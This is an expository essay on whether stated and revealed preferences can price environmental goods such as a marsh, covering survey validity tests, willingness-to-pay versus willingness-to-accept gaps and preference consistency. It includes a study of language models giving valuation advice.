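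Suppose the old gate takes two days to lower the water, so the keeper opens it two days before heavy rain. The council then installs a pump that does the job in two hours. A machine that copies the keeper will still drain the marsh two days early, needlessly depriving the herons of their feeding ground. A machine that has learned that he wants the houses to stay dry and the herons to keep nesting can wait until the rain is close. He chose when to open the gate based on both what he wanted and how long the gate took, and nobody needed to distinguish the two until the pump arrived.

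Justin Fu and colleagues showed the same effect with a simulated four-legged robot, as Rawat and Rust describe. When they disabled two of its legs, a version trained only to imitate earlier movements failed completely, while a version with a reward function designed to carry over to new conditions learned to crawl. The reward function is guaranteed to carry over only if actions have predictable effects and rewards depend only on the state.

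The keeper may also sometimes fall asleep and leave the gate open all night by mistake. Anyone predicting the water level should allow for that, but a machine acting on his behalf should shut the gate.

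## Whether survey answers behave as preferences should

A survey about the marsh records only what residents say they would do, whereas the sluice keeper's logbook records what he did. If a resident says the marsh is worth 100 dollars to her, nobody can check her answer against the true figure. Economists instead ask whether survey answers behave as true values would, and they have argued over the results since the 1980s.

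### Kinds of validity

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, list the checks that economists use. One is content validity, which requires the questionnaire to describe the good, the payment and the decision clearly and credibly. How the good is described can change its estimated value. Lupi, Herriges and colleagues (2023), in *Getting off the ladder*, found that combining several river services into one water quality index can give lower benefit estimates than valuing each service separately.

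Construct validity concerns the answers and has two parts. Answers have convergent validity if different ways of measuring the same value agree, as when a survey of anglers and a study of their travel costs give similar figures. They have theoretical validity if they change as economic theory predicts, for example by rising with the size of the marsh. Researchers test criterion validity by comparing the answers with a measure closer to the true value, usually real payments. Reliability is whether people give the same answers when a researcher repeats the survey.

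Economists also ask whether respondents have a reason to tell the truth. A question is incentive compatible if a truthful answer is in the respondent's interest. A single vote on a compulsory tax can meet this condition, but a question about a voluntary fund does not. A resident who wants to save the marsh can say she would give 100 dollars to encourage the council to start the fund, then leave the giving to her neighbours. A survey is consequential if respondents believe it might affect what happens. If they don't, no answer serves them better than any other, and economic theory does not predict what they will say.

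The simplest prediction to test is that fewer people vote yes as the tax rises. Carson and colleagues reported that this holds in almost every survey. In *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) examined 120 data sets from 51 articles and found that support was higher at the higher price in 22 per cent of comparisons between two prices. Chance could explain much of this, because on average only 71 people saw each price. With groups of that size, a true fall in support from 50 to 45 per cent would look like a rise more than a quarter of the time.

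### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A scope test checks whether people will pay more for more of a good. William Desvousges and colleagues presented the best-known failure at the Exxon symposium. They asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to cover oil ponds that were killing migratory waterfowl in the Rocky Mountain region. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The means usually quoted from the study are $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the mean by only 10%, so the implied price per bird fell from 4 cents to about 0.04 cents.

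Carson and colleagues reply that the shoppers could have gone by the percentages in the questionnaire, which also described the birds as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of a population of 8.5 million. Read that way, the three programmes were all small and rather similar. This is a fair criticism of the questionnaire, but it implies that the amounts shoppers said they would pay depended on which description they focused on, which is close to what the attitude model predicts.

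They make a similar complaint about Kahneman and Knetsch's survey in Vancouver, where people offered nearly as much for rescue equipment alone as for a long list of services that included it. Economists call this pattern embedding. Kahneman and Knetsch had interviewed people briefly by telephone and had not made clear what the money would buy or who would provide it.

A scope test checks whether people will pay more for a large programme than for a small one. If researchers ask the same person about both, she will usually offer more for the large one, but she may only be trying to look consistent. Asking a separate group about each programme is a stricter test. In 1997 Carson reviewed the separate-group tests done since 1984 and found that 31 studies had detected a difference and four had not. Most came from surveys meant to inform policy, which generally had larger samples and more careful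 questionnaires than the well-known studies that found no difference.

Some failures may be due to weak statistical tests. Peter Diamond and colleagues asked people what they would pay to protect wilderness areas of different sizes, and found no significant difference between the amounts (p = 0.42, where p is the chance of a difference at least as large if size did not matter). Carson and Nicholas Flores argued that the test would have missed even large differences. They ran a regression on the same data and found that WTP depended on acreage (p = 0.01).

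A survey can pass a scope test with any statistically significant increase in WTP, however small. *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk* shows how much the increase can vary. Households would pay $25.11 a year for a large improvement in the state of one wetland fish, the pugnose shiner, and $80 for five species that included it, or $16 per species. For river fish, by contrast, the amount per species rose when the survey covered several. Theory allows both patterns, since a person may care less about the fifth species than the first, or may care more about a healthy river than about any one species in it.

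Carson and colleagues think it riskier to dismiss a survey because respondents would pay little more for a larger amount of a good than to believe it, since people may want little more once they have a reasonable amount. That is possible, but if researchers can always explain a flat response this way, no survey can fail the scope test. They would need separate evidence that respondents had enough of the good.

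Defenders acknowledge that small risks of death are a weak point. If people would pay the same 10 dollars to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to avoid one twice as large, the implied value of a statistical life is either a million dollars or half a million, and the analyst has no good reason to prefer either. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found almost no response to the size of the risk when they described it only in words. With one of their visual aids, WTP rose nearly in proportion to the reduction in risk, so better questionnaires can remove some failures of scope.

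### Adding up the parts

Carson and colleagues give a stylised example of how values depend on order. One group of people in Chicago would pay 100 dollars for cleaner air in Chicago and then another 30 for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. A second group, asked in the opposite order, would pay 60 for the Grand Canyon and then 70 for Chicago. People would pay less for an improvement when it comes second because they have less money left, and they may also want it less once they have the first. Both groups would pay 130 dollars for the pair. An analyst who valued each improvement as if it were the only one on offer would get 100 and 60, and would overstate the value of the pair by 30 dollars.

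Economists can allow for this by valuing each part on top of the parts before it. Suppose a resident would pay *a* for the northern half of the marsh, N, and after paying that would give a further *b* for the southern half, S. By the definition of WTP,

u(m − a, N) = u(m, none)

u(m − a − b, N + S) = u(m − a, N)

Together the two equations imply that u(m − a − b, N + S) = u(m, none), so a + b is exactly what she would pay for the whole marsh, however closely one half can substitute for the other.

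In 2015 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train published a test of this kind, using a survey about water quality in an Oklahoma river and lake. Separate groups valued the whole programme and its parts, and respondents valuing a later part were asked to treat the earlier parts as already in place. The values for the parts added up to far more than the value for the whole programme.

Substitution cannot explain the result, because people valued each part as an addition to the earlier ones. Income can hardly explain it either. The respondents had not paid for the earlier parts, so they had slightly more to spend than the equations assume, but an extra 100 dollars makes someone with 50,000 dollars only 0.2 per cent richer. Carson and colleagues also report that the amounts people state in surveys usually rise much less than in proportion to income.

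In 2020, John Whitehead reanalysed the same votes and found that the gap was no longer statistically significant under most of the other standard ways of estimating the mean. This makes the failure less certain, but it does not show that the parts add up, because even a large gap can be statistically insignificant when the margin of error is wide. Results may differ for other goods. *Measuring Benefits from Spatially-Explicit Surface Water Quality Improvements* concludes that analysts may be justified in valuing small local water projects separately and adding up the results.

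### When the money is real

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that had measured both amounts by the same method. The median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35, though some ratios were much higher. At the median ratio, someone who says they would pay 100 dollars would actually pay about 74.

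Experimenters can look for the source of the bias by telling people what a good is worth to them. In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, Taylor and others (2001) told participants how much cash they would each receive if the group voted for a policy and how much it would cost them. When the money was real, 16.1 per cent of votes went against the voter's own interest, compared with 16.8 per cent when it was imaginary. Most of the errors came when the value and the cost were within a dollar of each other, and they did not favour either side. People can evidently vote truthfully in an imaginary referendum when they know what the result is worth to them. The experiment does not show whether they would do so in a survey about the herons, where residents have to judge the value for themselves and may want to look generous.

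Some researchers try to reduce the bias by warning respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Others ask each respondent who votes yes how sure she is, and count only the surest as yes votes. Both methods can bring stated amounts close to real ones. But the analyst must choose how strong to make the warning or how sure a respondent must be, and has no real payments for the marsh to guide that choice.

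Making the survey matter addresses people's reasons for answering more directly. *Truth in Consequentiality* reports a field experiment whose treatments ranged from binding payments to choices with no financial consequences. Its results suggest that people can answer truthfully if they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. In other experimental referendums, advisory votes gave values similar to those from binding votes when participants thought their votes counted, but biased values when they didn't. In an ordinary survey, however, respondents decide for themselves whether to believe that it matters. In a survey about rivers, for example, those who believe it may trust the government more or care more about rivers, so comparing them with the sceptics doesn't isolate the effect of the belief.

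The format of the question can affect how much people say they would pay, even when they really have to pay. *Valuing Water Quality Improvements in Midwestern Ecosystems*, the final report of an EPA-funded research project, describes experiments in which people voted on tree planting to improve water quality in the Mississippi basin. The amounts people would pay were statistically equivalent across formats when each format rewarded truthful answers. But in a follow-up experiment, the amounts differed considerably depending on whether people were offered one policy and the status quo or two policies and the status quo. With two policies, what people would pay for one depended heavily on what the other was. About half of recently published stated preference studies use this three-option format.

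### The exchange of 2012

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three articles assessing this evidence. Jerry Hausman argued that no number was better than a survey number, because people overstate what they would pay, demand much more to give up a good than they would pay for it, and give answers that fail tests of scope and adding up. Carson answered that surveys give accurate amounts when the question is incentive compatible and respondents think that it matters, and that many of the failures came from surveys that did not meet those conditions. Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao reviewed each kind of validity and found a mixed record, but judged that a carefully constructed number was now likely to be more useful than none in most cases.

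Hausman counts a failed test against contingent valuation itself, while Carson counts it against the particular survey, so they could agree about every experiment and still disagree about the method. Carson's approach is reasonable if researchers can say in advance which surveys are good. But if they call a survey bad only after it fails, no result could count against the method. The later Oklahoma test is harder for Carson's side to blame on a bad survey, because leading practitioners had designed the original questionnaire.

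More recent work has found that WTP estimates also depend on the statistical method. Whitehead and colleagues begin with a textbook exercise about turning farmland back into wetland, in which support falls from 91 per cent at 5 dollars to 2 per cent at 50. Six ways of estimating WTP all give between 18 and 21 dollars. In real data sets, however, almost a quarter of respondents on average still voted yes at or near the highest price, so much of the estimated mean depends on the shape assumed for the curve relating support to price. The choice of estimator can also determine whether two groups' amounts differ significantly, and so whether a survey passes a scope test. An agency that relies on one estimator may therefore mistake the effect of a statistical assumption for a fact about what people want.

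### Clean water near home and far away

A recent survey about rivers had most of the features that defenders recommend. Vossler, Dolph and colleagues (2023), in *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters*, asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins about cleaner water. They described the water's condition on a six-level scale from a natural state to extreme degradation. Ecologists with data from 19,000 sites worked with graphic artists to turn the levels into pictures and plain descriptions (Barncard 2023, *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*). The 2,000 households saw maps of present and improved conditions and voted on several policies, at taxes of between 20 and 750 dollars a year for five years. According to the EPA, respondents understood the scale and thought that the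 survey mattered.

People responded sensibly to the quality of the water. Alexander and Kling reproduce the estimated means, in 2021 dollars. Households would pay $492 a year to bring their local watershed, the area that drains into a river, up to at least level 2, and $217 to bring it up to at least level 3. The level 2 policy delivers everything in the level 3 policy and more, so households should be willing to pay at least as much for it. People also valued a one-level improvement about twice as highly in their local watershed ($316) as in a distant one ($165).

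The effect of area was stranger, because people would pay more to improve a larger area near home but not to improve the whole study region, which contains their home. The project's final report puts a one-level improvement at about 150 dollars for a small home watershed and over 315 for the larger one around it, but the mean for the same improvement across the region was only 300. In the version of the survey that Alexander and Kling used, the region is about 25 times larger than the local watershed. The other two policies showed the same pattern, at 463 dollars for the region against 492 locally for one, and 207 against 217 for the other.

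All of these small falls could be sampling error. The standard errors for the one-level improvement are 13 dollars for the local watershed and 12 for the region, so if the errors are independent, the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 20 dollars, but not with people adding the full 165 dollars for even one distant watershed. Alexander and Kling warn that comparisons with the human means are approximate, and that those means average over respondents' own watersheds, which vary in size. The ratio of 25 is therefore uncertain for people, but the puzzle remains, because Vossler and colleagues themselves found no additional benefit from extending a policy beyond the home watershed.

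Such answers could still reflect a preference. A household might want some clean water somewhere, prefer it nearby, and not care about distant rivers once its own is clean. Respondents may also have doubted that the proposed tax would be enough to clean up such a large region, or thought that people elsewhere should pay for their own rivers. Another explanation, from the attitude model, is that respondents pictured one clean river whichever map they saw.

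*Information Scripts and the Incentive Compatibility of Discrete Choice Experiments* (Vossler, Keiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of water quality in the Midwest in which some respondents were told to consider each vote separately from the others. These respondents would pay more for improvements over a larger area, while those who did not get the instruction would pay less for the larger area. The researchers attribute the difference to strategic voting. A resident who would accept either a local or a regional plan, but prefers the local plan at its price, may vote against the regional plan to improve the local plan's chances. Her vote then understates what the regional plan is worth to her. A single sentence of instructions can apparently reverse the result of a scope test, which supports Carson's claim that incentives matter but also shows how easily the estimated amounts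 can change.

People elsewhere may value a whole region more. *Spatial dimensions of water quality value in New England river networks* found that WTP responded to improvements across the region as well as near home. For the Midwest, an analyst can take 300 dollars as a household's value for the whole programme but should not add up separate values for each watershed. No one in the survey offered to pay 4,276 dollars, the total per household from adding 316 dollars for the local watershed to 165 dollars for each of 24 distant ones.

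### Six language models as household advisers

Alexander and Kling put the same survey to six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers and firms already use such models in place of survey respondents, and people ask them whether a purchase or a ballot measure is worth its cost. The models voted as advisers to a family of four. An adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who fails the same scope test may have found the question hard.

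The models voted ten times on each combination of nine policies, ten annual taxes from 20 to 3,000 dollars and three household incomes, for a total of 16,200 votes. At an income of 75,000 dollars, two older models failed the price test. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even at 3,000 dollars a year, and GPT-4o mini did so 87 per cent of the time at that price. Two others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, valued the whole region less than the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons.

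The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. At the highest tax, support fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Both would pay less for a distant watershed than for a local one, and at least as much for the region as for the local one. But their WTP was far higher than that of the people surveyed. The table gives estimated WTP for a one-level improvement, in dollars a year. The models were advising a household with an income of 75,000 dollars, about the average in the human sample.

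| | Local watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |

Across all nine policies, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, both models' estimates rose at least in proportion to income, and in some cases more than twice as fast as income. The amounts people give usually rise much more slowly.

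The human means are only estimates of the true values, and if people overstate what they would pay, as the studies of hypothetical bias suggest, the models' amounts are even further from what households would really pay. The wording also affected some models a good deal. When Alexander and Kling asked four older models for a maximum instead of a vote, letting the models reason first multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

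Alexander and Kling could not score comparisons in the tests where both amounts exceeded 3,000 dollars. They also did not swap the order of yes and no, so a tendency to say yes might explain the older models' flat responses. Newer models may have learned from published studies which answers would pass. A model could also pass by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance, without considering anything about the river.

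We should trust an adviser only if it passes the theoretical tests, since recommending paying less for strictly more is an error whatever the true values are. But passing is not enough, because the tests check only whether amounts change in the right direction. If we multiplied every human mean by four, each comparison between policies would stay the same, but some of the advice would change. For a local improvement that costs a household 500 dollars a year, the mean of the people surveyed implies voting no, while the estimates from both of the newest models imply voting yes.

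## Whether one person's choices fit a single ordering

Many economists trust choices more than survey answers because people bear the consequences of their choices. But house purchases, fishing trips and the sluice keeper's logbook reveal a person's preferences only if that person's choices are consistent with a single ordering of the options. If a birdwatcher's choices imply that she prefers the marsh to the road on Monday and the road to the marsh on Tuesday, and nothing she cares about has changed, no single utility function can represent both preferences.

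### What consistent choices prove

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on choices alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Suppose a fishing trip costs 10 dollars in May and a restaurant meal costs 20, and the shopper spends 100 dollars on two trips and four meals. In June the prices swap, and she spends 100 dollars on four trips and two meals. The June basket would have cost only 80 dollars in May, so her May purchase revealed a preference for the May basket. But the May basket would have cost only 80 dollars in June, so her June purchase revealed the opposite preference. No fixed ranking in which more is better fits both purchases.

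Longer chains of purchases can conflict in the same way. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that such conflicts are the only obstacle. If a finite record of prices and purchases contains none, there is a utility function under which every basket was the best the shopper could afford. To test for this, we look for a score u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

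u(j) ≤ u(i) + λ(i) × (cost of basket j at i's prices − cost of basket i at i's prices)

λ is what an extra dollar was worth to her at the time. In the example the bracket is −20 both ways, so each basket would have to score lower than the other, which is impossible. Afriat also measured how serious a conflict is. The conflict in her choices disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what she spent, so her choices score 0.8 out of 1.

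The theorem shows that a shopper whose choices are consistent behaves as if she were maximising some function. It does not show that she actually was, and more than one function will usually fit her choices. Choices can also pass a consistency test because the data make failure unlikely. In *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, Auer (2026) studied the breakfast cereal purchases of 2,282 households in two American towns, and 99.7 per cent passed the basic test. But the data gave prices only for the cereals that a household bought, and Auer let the missing prices take any values that would make the choices consistent. The pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how consistent the households were.

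### Tastes that grow with use

Choices made at different times can also seem to conflict because the earlier ones changed the person. A resident might pay $5 for her first morning of birdwatching and $20 for her thirtieth. Her choices can still fit one ordering if she ranks whole sequences of mornings instead of single mornings.

Auer extends Afriat's test to preferences that depend on what a person consumed in the previous period. The test concerns characteristics of products, such as sugar, and what a shopper pays for one more unit of sugar then has two parts:

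price = value of the sugar now + effect of today's sugar on later enjoyment

In Auer's worked example, a consumer buys 2 units of a sugary good in the first period and 3 in the second, at a price of 1. A tax of 0.3, charged only in the first period, reduces her first purchase to 1.8. She then starts the second period with a weaker habit, so she buys 2.9 even though the tax has ended. She would pay 1.3 for the last unit she bought under the tax, but only 1.2 of that is present enjoyment. An analyst who ignored habits could report the 1.3 correctly but would miss the second-period fall, which is a third of the total fall in consumption.

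The cereal data do not show that such habits are strong. Once Auer required the price of each box to equal the combined value of its characteristics, 52.4 per cent of households passed the test when the model excluded habits, and 54.7 per cent passed when it included habits for sugar and sodium. Including habits moved 53 households from failing to passing, but it could not have moved any the other way, because the model without habits is a special case of the model with them. A typical period in the data also lasted about three months, which is a long time for a craving to last. Most failures occurred because the prices did not fit the characteristics, so they are not evidence that people's tastes were inconsistent.

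### Duty, manners and mistaken beliefs

Amartya Sen argued that even perfectly consistent choices need not measure a person's welfare. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment. A resident acts from sympathy if she gives money to flooded neighbours because their distress makes her miserable. She acts from commitment if she gives because she thinks it right, although she would be better off keeping the money. If two residents with these different motives gave the same amounts in every situation, one utility function would represent both, but it would not measure the welfare of the one who acted from commitment. Choices that rest on false beliefs, like the commuter's about the road, can be just as consistent.

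Sen also argued that sensible choices can fail the consistency tests. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Her ranking has reversed if the options are "an apple" and "nothing", but she is consistent if taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. The second description is plainly better here. But an economist who can redescribe the options whenever choices conflict will never find an inconsistent person. Someone has to judge which differences people can reasonably care about, and they can't do so from the choices alone.

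### Two amounts from one ordering

The apparent inconsistency that matters most for pricing the marsh is that people usually demand more to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Part of this gap between WTA and WTP can come from a single ordering. Suppose a resident's utility is ln(money) + ln(quality), where quality is the state of the marsh. She has 100 dollars, and a restoration plan would double quality from 1 to 2. Her WTP for the plan satisfies

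ln(100 − WTP) + ln 2 = ln 100 + ln 1, so WTP = 50

Her WTA to forgo it satisfies

ln(100 + WTA) + ln 1 = ln 100 + ln 2, so WTA = 100

Her choices are consistent, even though one amount is twice the other. If her utility were instead money + 50 × quality, 50 dollars of ordinary spending would always make up for not having the improvement, and both amounts would be 50 dollars.

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap between the two amounts depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, divided by how easily other goods can substitute for it. Horowitz and McConnell (2000) summarise this general result in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*. When a good has few substitutes, the gap can be enormous. The woman in Aldred's example would pay 30,000 dollars for the marsh, but no sum could compensate her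 for losing it. Her gap is infinite, but her choices still fit a single ordering.

Because economists can rarely measure how well other goods replace a marsh, they could explain almost any gap this way. Horowitz and McConnell therefore test a different consequence of having one ordering. If the resident takes her WTA instead of the improvement, she is exactly as well off as if she had the improvement and her original money. So with the extra money in hand, she would be willing to pay all of it for the improvement:

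WTP at (income + WTA) = WTA

The resident's choices in the example can fit a single ordering, since she would pay 100 dollars if she had 200. Another person might pay 1 dollar for a pen but want 7 dollars to part with it. If she has a single ordering, a gift of 7 dollars must raise what she would pay for the pen from 1 dollar to 7, an increase equal to 86 per cent of the gift.

### Gaps that one ordering cannot explain

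The average ratio of WTA to WTP was about seven in the 45 studies that Horowitz and McConnell collected for *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*. The goods included chocolates, hunting licences, nuclear waste sites and nasty-tasting liquids. The ratios were highest for health and public goods and lowest for lotteries and other forms of money, which is roughly the order that Hanemann's result predicts. But the ratios seem too large to be plausible. They imply that people would put between 52 and 90 per cent of any extra income towards the item in the experiment, depending on the type of good, and that a 1 per cent rise in income would raise WTP by at least 80 per cent. Surveys find that income has only a modest effect on WTP.

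An experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler avoids the question of substitutes. They gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same sums. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that both groups faced the same outcomes, because everyone would leave with either a mug or the money. In the notation of the example, the sum that a chooser finds just as good as the mug satisfies the equation for WTA, so a single ordering implies no gap between selling and choosing, however few substitutes there are. But the median valuation was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers.

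People also tend to keep what they have when no prices are involved. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, describes experiments in which people were given either a mug or a large chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. Most kept what they had been given. Similarly, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheaper car insurance policy that limited their right to sue and a more expensive one that did not. Drivers who made no choice got the cheaper policy in New Jersey but the full one in Pennsylvania, and large majorities in both states stayed with whichever their state had set. Some drivers may not have bothered to decide, in which case their policies do not reveal which they preferred.

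Substitutes and experience affect the gap. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that a substitute narrowed the gap but did not close it. In Shogren, Shin and Kliebenstein's *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994), the two amounts converged for candy bars and mugs, but stayed apart for a reduction in health risk even when people took part in the market repeatedly. This is a problem for valuing a marsh, which has few substitutes and which people have no experience of selling.

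Jonathan Chapman and colleagues ran experiments with real payments on representative samples of American adults. The amount people would pay for a lottery ticket (WTP) was at best slightly correlated with the amount they would demand to give it up (WTA), even though someone who would pay a lot for a ticket ought also to demand a lot for it. An analyst therefore can't recover each person's WTA by multiplying their WTP by a fixed ratio such as seven.

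The usual explanation of the gap is loss aversion, meaning that people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A loss-averse resident has a separate ranking of the options for each starting point. Sugden (2005), in *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, describes Hanemann's suggestion that the standard model can account for this if utility depends on the starting point as well as on what a person ends up with. Sugden replies that a utility function is supposed to represent preferences, and people do not have preferences between starting points. Even if someone could choose a starting point, she would already be at one when she chose. The revised function may predict behaviour well, but it no longer gives the council one ranking of the marsh and the road.

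### Which amount fits a loss

The choice between measuring willingness to pay and willingness to accept can decide whether a project goes ahead. Knetsch cites an early survey in which duck hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to save a marsh but would demand $1,044 to accept its loss. If a road that destroyed the marsh were worth $500 for each hunter affected, its benefits would exceed the loss measured by the first figure but not the second.

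Knetsch argues that WTA is the right measure of a loss, and that analysts who use WTP will approve too many harmful projects and set damages too low to deter polluters. He rejects the defence that WTP is the cautious choice, since a figure that understates the damage is not cautious for those who suffer it. He makes an exception only when people would pay more to save the marsh than the road is worth, because the council can then reject the road without knowing their WTA.

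The argument is sound if the marsh counts as something residents already have, which is partly a question of legal rights. But willingness to accept is still hard to measure. People protest when a survey asks what they would accept, and Knetsch himself doubts that surveys like the one of hunters measure economic values at all.

### When prices contradict choices

The museum visitors who chose check-ups over dolphins, but offered more money for dolphins, were answering hypothetical questions. Psychologists had already found the same kind of reversal with gambles. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared a safe bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a long shot, with a low chance of a large one. A typical pair offered:

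- a 35 in 36 chance of winning 4 dollars, otherwise losing 1 dollar
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning 16 dollars, otherwise losing 1.50

The average result is about 3.85 dollars for each. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

If a person prices the long shot at 6 dollars and the safe bet at 4, and each price is the sum she finds just as good as the bet, her preferences are circular. She prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot is as good to her as 6 dollars, 6 dollars is better than 4, and 4 dollars is as good to her as the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had confused people or paid them too little to think carefully. They ran their own experiments in 1979 to rule out such explanations, and the reversals persisted.

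Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced most of the reversals to people overpricing the long shot, probably because someone who has to name a sum of money focuses too much on the largest prize. On that account, most people's choices between bets are not circular, and the error is in the prices they name. This is still a problem for cost-benefit analysts, who need prices.

People also change their minds for no visible reason. Sugden reports that when experimenters offer the same pair of lotteries twice in one session, about a quarter of people typically switch their choice. Random switching is less of a problem for an analyst than systematic reversal, because it tends to average out across a large group.

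### Looking for the preferences behind the mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term they take from Daniel Hausman, who supports the approach. They describe a version that Han Bleichrodt and two colleagues designed for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model to the answers that allows for loss aversion and for giving too much or too little weight to certain probabilities, then sets both effects to zero and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

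Two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais show what the correction assumes. Many people prefer 500,000 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 500,000. Anyone who values gambles by their average utility must choose the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times, because the first choice only adds the same 89 per cent chance of 500,000 to both options in the second. The corrected model treats the usual answers as a misjudgement of probability. But the experimenters told people the probabilities, and Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone who has just read "1 per cent" believes it is some other number.

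Infante and colleagues make the general point with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Purifying Joe's preferences means working out what he would take if he had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. They imagine a man with Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. This man knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If those facts do not determine which is better for him, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. On this view, economists who assume that he must have a fixed preference are imagining a perfectly rational agent inside Joe, with Joe's psychology as a faulty shell around it.

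Defenders can reply that some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that this is true of households that pay more than they need to for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Bleichrodt and colleagues also defend their method as the best available when a doctor has to act on poor data. Infante and colleagues accept that too, as long as the doctor claims only to have tidied the patient's answers, not to have discovered hidden preferences. Defenders can also reply that an analyst can correct false beliefs, such as the commuter's about his journey time, without assuming that the person has a view on everything. But no comparable fact shows whether $7.12 or $3.12 is the mistaken value for the mug, and the critique is strongest in such cases.

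### Leaving some options unranked

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that lets an analyst rank options without knowing the person's true preference. It ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose a student would sell a mug she owns for 7 dollars or more but, if offered either a mug or money, would take any sum above 3 dollars. The rule ranks the mug above 2 dollars and 8 dollars above the mug. It does not rank the mug against 5 dollars, because she would keep a mug she already owned but take the money if offered either one.

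The rule can't rank options in a circle. If it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But the rule may leave many pairs of options unranked. If one duck hunter had the average amounts in Knetsch's example, the council could not use the rule to determine whether compensation of 500 dollars would make up for losing the marsh.

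Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing such ranges by ignoring choices that people made when they could not pay attention, process the information or carry out their intentions. That would exclude a choice made under a misleading tariff. It would not obviously exclude either the seller's choice or the chooser's, so the range for the mug would stay the same. A range is still useful to the council, because a road worth 2,000 dollars to the town for each hunter who loses the marsh would pass on either measure, and one worth 100 would fail on both.

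### Simulating a market

Sugden proposes that cost-benefit analysis imitate a competitive market instead of looking for coherent preferences, because a market can work without them. For example, a woman might sell an object for any price from £10 upwards at 10.30, but pay no more than £5 to get it back at 10.35. No single stable ranking of goods and money explains this, but at each moment she wants to sell for more or buy for less, which is all a market requires. Sugden defines a person's surplus from a transaction as the most they would pay at that moment, on top of its terms, and still go ahead. He argues that competitive markets bring about every trade that everyone involved would accept at the time, and that this is valuable even if each person's preferences are incoherent.

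When the amount people would pay depends on how they would pay it, Sugden chooses the method closest to a market. To value a beach, he would find out what each visitor would give up for her own access, rather than ask her to vote on a tax. Most defenders of surveys prefer the referendum. When people's wishes change over time, he uses what they would pay at the moment of consumption, because that is what sellers respond to. If a man plans in the morning to drink little, drinks heavily in the evening and regrets it the next day, Sugden still counts his gain as whatever he would pay in the bar. Anyone who wants cost-benefit analysis to measure welfare will object to that. Sugden answers that the analysis should supply a standard set of accounts, which people with different values can use as they see fit.

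Sugden agrees with Knetsch that WTP measures gains and WTA measures losses, but he would measure both after people have adjusted to the change. Students in experiments start to treat a mug as their own within minutes, which suggests that people can also get used to being without something fairly quickly. If so, the amount residents demand before the marsh goes will exaggerate what they lose over the following decades. Sugden allows for exceptions. Many Californians still regret the flooding of the Hetch Hetchy valley, which the government approved in 1913, perhaps because they think the valley ought to be in its natural state. Residents might come to feel the same about the marsh.

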